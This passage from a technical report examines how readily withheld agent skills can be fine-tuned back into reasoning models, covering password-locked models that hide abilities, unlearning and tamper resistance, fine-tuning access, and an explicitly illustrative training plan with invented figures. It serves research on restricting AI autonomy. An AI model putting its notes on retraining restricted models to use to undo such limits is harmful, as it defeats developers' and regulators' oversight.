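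Kimi-Dev's early lead also shrank on less familiar work. Yang and colleagues tested the same versions on newer software problems and on problems in nine programming languages. The reasoner led clearly when agent data were scarce, but the raw model came closer with more data.

Without any agent fine-tuning, the model was a worse agent after RL than before it. Yang and colleagues suspect that RL had tied the model to the pipeline's format. A developer who tested only the released model would have taken its low score as a sign that the restriction worked, but the deficit disappeared once fine-tuning began.

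### Other small-data results

Earlier work on software agents started from models without long reasoning training. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 491 successful trajectories and raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 7.0% to 20.6%. The trained models also got stuck in loops less often in nearly every setting. The model's score on a related benchmark fell after further training on 868 of its own successful trajectories.

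*SWE-smith* (2025) reports that a 32-billion-parameter coding model scored 28.2% after training on 500 trajectories, and 40.2% after training on the 5,016 that Yang and colleagues later used. Kimi-Dev reached 48.6% with the same data because it was larger and had longer preparation.

*LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used the smallest training set, fine-tuning GLM-4.5, an open model with 355 billion parameters, on 78 trajectories. Doctoral students produced each trajectory by working through a task with GPT-5 until it succeeded. GLM-4.5's average score on AgencyBench, a set of ten multi-part programming and research tasks, rose from 45.1% to 73.5%. The trajectories averaged 42,400 tokens, so the whole set comes to about 3.3 million tokens, less than half the size of Kimi-Dev's smallest subset.

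GLM-4.5 was already a capable agent, so the result shows how little data it takes to improve agent skill, but not how much it would take to create that skill. The training data may also have resembled the test. Xiao and colleagues' example query asks the model to build the board game Gomoku in stages, and so does one of AgencyBench's ten tasks. On tests without the scaffold used in training, the average rose only from 48.7% to 50.0%.

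The choice of data can matter more than the amount. When Xiao and colleagues trained GLM-4.5 on 260 trajectories from another collection, its AgencyBench score fell to 29.2%, and 10,000 from a third raised it only to 47.8%. In *SWE-Prime*, Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied the choice of data more carefully, using 32,161 successful software repairs. They favoured trajectories in which the agent read the code before editing, tested its repair afterwards and rarely repeated itself. They then trained only on the parts of each trajectory that a language model had graded as useful. The table gives the percentage of SWE-bench Verified problems solved.

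| Starting model | Before training | All trajectories | Random tenth | Selected tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 25.2 | 36.8 | 26.6 | 39.6 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 40.4 | 41.4 | 39.6 | 51.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 44.8 | 51.0 | 41.2 | 53.2 |

A developer who ran the recovery test on a random tenth of the trajectories would conclude that 3,200 of them barely help, and would badly underestimate what someone could achieve by choosing the same number carefully. After training on the random tenth, the first model's average run grew from 47 turns to 70, but it solved hardly any more problems. If the test had measured only persistence, the longer runs would have looked like progress.

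Zheng and colleagues chose their settings partly based on the third model's score on this same benchmark, so its advantage is probably a little inflated. The method also requires the full pool to choose from, though anyone can download this one. All three models could already act as agents to some degree.

*C-World* (2026) reports a similar effect for computer use. Models fine-tuned on 1,170 examples of choosing the right tool at the start of a task beat models trained on datasets about a hundred times larger. The examples cover only that first choice, so they show that tool choice can be taught with little data, but not how much data a model would need to learn to carry out a week-long project.

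Of these starting models, only Kimi-Dev resembles a strong reasoner whose developer held back most agent training. None of the studies measured a time horizon, and none used a model close to the frontier.

### Missing habits and missing facts

Fine-tuning a model to find out what it can really do is an older idea than agent training. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) trained models to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover those abilities without it. A few good demonstrations were often enough, even when they came from a restricted domain. When the researchers could judge answers but had no demonstrations, RL often worked too, but less reliably.

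Those models had the skill all along. Researchers who try to remove knowledge from a model also test how easily it can be trained back in. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) notes that recent studies treat resistance to relearning as the main criterion of success, and it describes a model that never saw the unwanted material as the gold standard. A developer who withholds agent training is trying to build such a model directly. For some kinds of knowledge, models that never saw the material resist relearning fairly well.

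*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) measured how many tokens of the withheld material a model had to train on to match the knowledge of a model trained on unfiltered data. A model that had learned the material and then undergone a standard removal method needed about 13 million tokens. A model trained on strictly filtered data needed about 92 million, as did one trained with the paper's own method, which confines the unwanted knowledge to weights that the developer can then delete. The filtered biology models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood even longer training on the withheld material.

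The 92 million tokens are about 11 times what Kimi-Dev needed to match the raw model, but the models and the measures of recovery differ too much for the ratio to mean much by itself. A plausible reason for the gap is that a model has to learn facts one at a time. Learning one Portuguese tax deadline, for example, doesn't help it predict the next. By contrast, a habit such as reading an error message before trying again applies to every project, and one trajectory may show it dozens of times. A strong reasoner has also been trained on many manuals and bug reports, so it can already predict what a careful person would do next and mainly has to start doing it.

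The password-locked models fit this explanation, because demonstrations in a narrow domain restored abilities outside it. But some models need a lot of training to learn habits. Pi and colleagues trained small Qwen3 models on hundreds of thousands of terminal trajectories, and the models still failed most of their tasks. Keeping track of a project for days may also be a different skill from reading error messages, and the crafting-game experiments of Men and colleagues suggest that a few long examples do not teach a small model to make long plans.

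Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that a model can lack a piece of information entirely and still learn it quickly. Anyone can rewrite a model's weights in a form that gives the same outputs but responds differently to further training. Lacking the information therefore does not guarantee slow recovery, because the guarantee would have to hold for whichever form learns fastest. The researchers construct a toy model that contains no information about its target, yet learns it in a single step.

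Rosati and colleagues then rewrote the *Deep Ignorance* models in this way. After the same number of updates, the rewritten filtered model was almost as accurate on the training questions as the unfiltered one. A different rewriting made the unfiltered model relearn more slowly than the filtered one. They conclude that filtering may have contributed little or nothing to the resistance to relearning. Their experiments were short, with three runs per condition, and the filtered model remained somewhat less accurate on questions it had not trained on. Even so, a developer should not report that a skill is hard to retrain after testing only one form of the weights.

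### Training that resists recovery

A developer could also try to make the restriction survive fine-tuning. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) extends existing knowledge-removal methods with a step that targets minor components of the model's internal representations. Models treated this way kept their general abilities. After a relearning attack, they regained some knowledge about cybersecurity and biology, but less than they would have without the added step.

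Those methods start from a model that already has the unwanted knowledge. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) addresses how to stop later training from adding a capability the model never had, which is closer to the developer's problem. If that worked for agent skill, it could suppress the skill rather than only delay it.

Any such method would probably struggle to block agent skill, because reasoning requires many of the same habits. Preventing a model from learning those habits from agent trajectories might also prevent it from learning them from mathematics, which would limit what the developer could do with the model later. The method would have to stop the model from combining the habits with tools and long tasks while still letting each habit improve. None of these experiments tested a method that does this.

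Claims of resistance are also hard to compare. According to *TamperBench* (2026), studies use different attacks, assumptions about the attacker and measures of success. It offers a common set of tools and tests 21 open-weight models, some with defences, against nine kinds of tampering. A similar common test for agent skill would let developers compare how much training it takes to restore that skill.

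### Who can do the fine-tuning

When a model's weights are public, anyone with modest equipment can try to train agent skill back in. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that an attack on a model that resists thousands of steps of fine-tuning may still take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Training an agent on whole trajectories takes somewhat more computing. Each of Yang and colleagues' runs took between several minutes and two hours, and *SWE-Next* (2026) used eight Nvidia A100 chips, which are several years old, to fine-tune a model on about 3,700 trajectories.

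Collecting the data used to be the larger expense. *SWE-smith* needed 17,906 attempts by an expert agent to get 6,457 successful ones. An outsider can now skip this stage because such collections are free to download. The developer can't recall the weights after release, so a recovery test has to happen before then, but developers seldom run one. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests from before its release.

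Some developers keep their weights private but sell fine-tuning, training a private copy of the model on examples the customer uploads. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) notes that fine-tuning attacks also threaten closed models through these services, though less acutely. The developer has more control than with public weights because it can inspect the uploads and refuse agent trajectories, which are fairly easy to recognise. It can also use the recovery curve to cap how much training each customer gets. If 8 million tokens restore the skill, for example, the cap could be a small fraction of that.

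The cap would have to cover all of a customer's jobs together, because a customer could otherwise continue training from a partly trained copy. It would also have to be low, since the *LIMI* set was only 3.3 million tokens. A few dozen carefully written examples could also look like ordinary business documents, so the developer would have to test some of the tuned copies for autonomy, which would cost more as the number of customers grows.

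If the developer offers neither weights nor tuning, outsiders can change only the prompt and the scaffold. They can paste demonstrations into the context or use the model's answers to train a different model that they control. Only the developer's staff and anyone who steals the weights could train the skill back into the model itself. A thief would need the same resources as someone working with public weights. If retraining takes few resources, a developer that changed its commercial strategy could turn the reasoner into an agent within days.

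If a developer keeps its model closed, nobody outside can measure the recovery curve, so regulators and customers have to accept the developer's word that the restriction would survive a serious attempt to undo it. To check, an outside evaluator needs permission to fine-tune copies of the model on data it chooses, at least for the length of the test.

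## A worked training plan that combines the restrictions

Combined restrictions can undercut each other, because a skill withheld at one stage can come back through another. Suppose a frontier developer wants a model that answers hard questions in mathematics and science, fails at a week of unattended work, and is difficult to turn into an agent. The developer plans the training run from pretraining to release, then a second run for a model that writes software repairs. Both runs are imaginary and their settings, limits and outcomes are illustrative, but numbers credited to a named source are real measurements.

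### Sizes and checks

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every training stage of an open 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from the Allen Institute for AI. The imaginary developer uses ten times as many tokens in the first three stages and roughly the same amounts afterwards.

| Stage | Olmo 3 | Imaginary run (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens | 55 trillion tokens |
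| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens | 1 trillion tokens |
| Long-context training | 100 billion tokens, 65,000-token window | 1 trillion tokens, 128,000-token window |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.25 million examples | 2.25 million examples |
| Preference tuning | 200,000 pairs of answers | 200,000 pairs of answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 105,000 problems, answers up to 32,000 tokens | 100,000 problems, answers up to 64,000 tokens |

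The developer needs a control model to measure how the restrictions affect reasoning, but training two frontier models from scratch would nearly double the cost. The first three stages took about 47 of the 56 days Olmo 3 needed. The control therefore branches off after pretraining and gets the same reasoning training, plus agent transcripts and long tool-use episodes.

Comparing each checkpoint with the previous one would not be enough, because mathematics scores also change for reasons unrelated to the restrictions. For example, Olmo 3's score on a group of mathematics tests fell from 69.7 to 61.4 during long-context training, which was not meant to limit its autonomy.

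After each stage, the developer checks that the model's reasoning scores are within 2 points of the control's. The developer then fine-tunes copies of the model on sets of 100 to 5,000 well-chosen agent trajectories to measure how many it takes to reach a four-hour time horizon. The number must be at least 1,000, or about 80 million tokens. The target is fixed at four hours because a frontier control's time horizon would probably be too long to measure reliably.

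Some tests take less compute because they need no fine-tuning. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) tracked several, such as how accurately a model rebuilds a file from its history of changes. Scores on these tests rose during midtraining but did not predict results after fine-tuning well enough to guide decisions. Giving every version the same short fine-tuning run worked better.

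### The mathematics and science reasoner

In pretraining, the developer filters out machine-generated agent transcripts but keeps manuals, bug reports and debugging discussions, because removing them would damage reasoning. To test the filter, the developer pretrains two 7-billion-parameter models, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. The developer starts the full run if the two models reason equally well and the filtered one has a higher recovery cost. Ettinger and colleagues also developed their recipe on models of this size or smaller. But small models can be much worse than large ones at applying skills learned on short tasks to long ones, so the developer measures the recovery cost again at full size.

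Midtraining combines mathematics, science and code with written chains of thought. When Ettinger and colleagues removed the chains of thought and the instruction examples from Olmo 3's midtraining mix, the mathematics score was 43.1 instead of 48.7. Some of Olmo 3's reasoning examples were written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, and they exercise skills such as managing goals, backtracking and debugging. In small trials, one set of these examples raised a mathematics score by about 14 points. Agents need the same skills, and OpenAI had trained o4-mini to use tools, so the developer keeps the exercises but has an earlier reasoner of its own, which never had agent training, write the answers. If the model's mathematics score falls more than 2 points behind the control's, the developer generates more answers and keeps only the correct ones before trying another teacher.

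For long-context training, the developer follows Olmo 3 in using scientific papers as the long documents, mixed with about twice as much short text. Other recipes rely on agent data, which in *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) make up 5.7% of the fine-tuning tokens with a 64,000-token window and 68.9% with a 256,000-token window. The developer rejects that mixture. It also rejects capping the window at 8,000 tokens, because the model could not then read a paper. To pass this stage, the model must match the control at answering questions about whole papers.

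The supervised fine-tuning examples contain no tool calls. Neither does Olmo 3's reasoning set, whose main teachers were two early reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. A current frontier model would write better answers, but the developer does not use one because most are also strong agents.

Training on records of another model using tools can teach a model the skills that the developer hoped to avoid by leaving out tool-use environments. KLong's attempts became six times longer after Liu and colleagues fine-tuned it on records of Claude working on tasks, before it had any reinforcement learning on long tasks. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the same approach at a larger scale, with about 300 billion tokens of trajectories that Claude, Qwen3-Coder and other strong models produced in simulated environments. The developer therefore searches every purchased dataset for alternating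 commands and outputs before training.

The developer applies the same rule about teachers to preference tuning, in which the model learns to favour the better of two answers. The better answer comes from the earlier reasoner and the worse one from a much smaller model. The developer then measures the recovery cost again.

In reinforcement learning, most problems allow the model one turn and no tools, which probably does little harm to its reasoning. In *Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter model trained on single attempts beat one trained over several turns when both were tested on a single attempt. The two did about equally well when tested over eight turns, so a one-turn cap in training does not stop a model from using more turns later, at least to retry the same question.

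The developer limits answers to 64,000 tokens rather than 16,000, because Olmo 3's answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens at this stage and hard problems need far more than the average. If more than 1% of correct answers use at least 90% of that limit, the developer raises it.

Chained problems weaken the turn cap because they teach a model to carry results forward within one answer, as in the *h1* experiments. But banning chains would probably hurt long proofs. The developer therefore allows chains of two problems and trains a side branch without any chains. If both branches have the same recovery cost, the ban achieves nothing and the developer can allow longer chains.

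For 20,000 of the science problems, the model may make up to four searches in an offline collection of papers. These are the only episodes with more than one step, so they are the only ones where myopic reward could make a difference. MONA combines myopic reward with an overseer's approval to guard against multi-step cheating, but four read-only searches leave little room for that. The developer therefore uses an ordinary reward for the final answer and compares the recovery cost with that of a branch trained without searches. If the model could write files or make forty searches, MONA would be worth the cost of the overseer.

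At release, the developer fixes the weights, does not publish them, stores nothing between sessions and offers no fine-tuning. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) comes with free reinforcement learning environments and the software to train on them, so an outsider who had the weights could train the model further without building the environments the developer left out.

A customer can replace the withheld memory with a notes file, which helped models slightly in the *CoReMem* experiments without any extra training. The final test therefore uses a scaffold with a loop, a notes file and a summariser. The model passes if its 50% time horizon in that scaffold stays below one hour. Testing it only in the developer's own product, which keeps no notes, would underestimate the autonomy customers could get.

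### The coding reasoner

The coding model reads a bug report and the relevant files and returns one patch, a proposed change to the code. It goes through the same stages, but its midtraining data include 300 billion tokens of software repositories, bug reports with their fixes, change histories and build logs.

The developer copies the software part of Singhal and colleagues' mixture but drops the agent traces, which made up 10% of the original. Singhal and colleagues tested this omission by giving a 30-billion-parameter model 100 billion tokens of midtraining with or without the traces, followed by identical agent fine-tuning. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified problems each version solved.

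| Midtraining | In the usual scaffold | Average over six scaffolds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7 | 48.1 |
| Without agent traces | 60.5 | 49.9 |
| With agent traces | 63.5 | 59.8 |

Ordinary software text added little to the model's skill as an agent, which supports leaving out the traces. But each figure comes from one training run, and Singhal and colleagues warn that differences of one or two points may be chance. The experiment also can't measure how much training it would take to recover that skill, because every version then trained on 100 billion tokens of mostly agent data. That is about 250 times the largest set used to turn Kimi-Dev into an agent, and a difference in how quickly the versions learned could have disappeared by then.

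The coding model needs a 256,000-token window because its prompts contain whole files. That window can also hold a long record of an agent's work.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes a patch, hidden tests determine the reward, and the episode ends. The developer rejects a repository environment in which the model could read the test results and try again. A fixed program can recover some of the performance lost by not letting the model retry. Yang and colleagues had Kimi-Dev write 40 patches and 40 tests for each problem, then used ordinary software to run the tests and choose a patch. This raised the share of problems solved from 48.0% to 60.4%. The developer therefore also trains the model to write tests, although agents need that skill too.

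The next table uses invented numbers to show how the recovery cost might change during the two runs. The coding column is loosely based on Kimi-Dev, whose earlier training sharply reduced the agent data it needed. The developer has set the minimum recovery cost at 1,000.

| Checkpoint | Mathematics and science: trajectories to recover | Coding: trajectories to recover |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | more than 5,000 | more than 5,000 |
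| After long-context training | more than 5,000 | 2,000 |
| After preference tuning | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| After reinforcement learning | 2,000 | 100 |

The coding model fails at the last checkpoint, partly because its reasoning tasks are steps in a software agent's job. It has practised finding the right file, writing a patch and writing a test. The recipe in *Let It Flow* starts in a similar way, with about 500 billion tokens of coding and reasoning material that includes locating bugs, repairing code and writing tests, and then moves on to agent trajectories. The mathematics model would still have to learn how to navigate a codebase.

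Improving a model's first patch also directly makes it a better agent, as it did for Kimi-Dev. The developer can't hold back the better patches, because the customer is paying for them.

Withholding memory has less effect on coding than on long proofs, because a coding project's files already record earlier work. An agent working on a long proof has no such record unless someone saves the lemmas.

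### Signs that the plan is failing

Autonomy may rise along with the reasoning scores, and some increase is normal even when the restrictions are working. The developer therefore tests the restricted model and the control at several points during reinforcement learning, for as long as the control's time horizon is short enough to measure. If the restricted model's horizon stays at about an eighth of the control's, the restriction is still working and better reasoning is lengthening both horizons. Excluding more from the training data would not prevent this, so the developer has to stop training when the restricted model's horizon reaches the one-hour limit, or raise the limit and say so publicly.

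Stopping reinforcement learning early can sacrifice a lot of reasoning ability. When Ettinger and colleagues extended Olmo 3's training from 750 steps to 2,300, its score on AIME 2025 rose from 72.5% to 78.1%, and performance had not levelled off.

If the restricted model's horizon instead rises from an eighth of the control's to half, the model is probably learning agent skills from something in its own training. The developer goes back to the last checkpoint that passed and repeats the stage without searches or chained problems. If the horizon is low again, the developer restores the two one at a time to find out which caused the rise.

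The Kimi-Dev results suggest that a developer who tests only the released model can miss a fall in the number of trajectories needed to fine-tune it into a strong agent. In the coding run, that number fell from 1,000 to 100. To find out why, the developer repeats reinforcement learning without the test-writing tasks. If the number rises to 800, those tasks caused most of the fall, and the developer can get tests from another model instead. It would then have to accept 800 as the minimum or look for what caused the rest of the fall. If the number stays near 100, repair skill is making the model easy to convert. The developer can then stop training earlier, or treat the model as a strong agent by keeping its weights secret and refusing to sell fine-tuning.

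These repeats take relatively little time late in training, since the stages after long-context training took about nine of Olmo 3's 56 days. A leak from pretraining takes much longer to fix, so the developer tests the filter on small models first.

The third sign is a loss of reasoning on long problems. An average score can hide this loss, so the developer reports separate results for short questions, chains of problems, long proofs and questions about whole papers. It also repeats each test because some scores vary by chance. Ettinger and colleagues found a standard deviation between runs of about 1.5 points on GPQA and about 0.5 on AIME 2024, so a single 2-point drop on GPQA is weak evidence of a real loss.

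If the loss is real, the developer relaxes one restriction at a time in a side branch. It starts with the limit on answer length, because that is quick to change, then allows longer chains, and finally tries a stronger teacher. It drops a restriction if doing so raises the score on long problems by at least 2 points and reduces the number of trajectories needed to recover agent skills by less than a quarter. For example, if chains of four raise the score on long proofs by 5 points and reduce the trajectories needed from 2,000 to 1,900, the developer drops the limit of two. If a stronger teacher also adds 5 points but reduces the trajectories needed to 600, the developer keeps the weaker teacher and accepts the loss.

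After dropping any restriction, the developer has to repeat all the tests with the remaining restrictions in place. Longer chains might have little effect on a model that never uses tools, but they could help a model that makes four searches learn to carry results from one search to the next.
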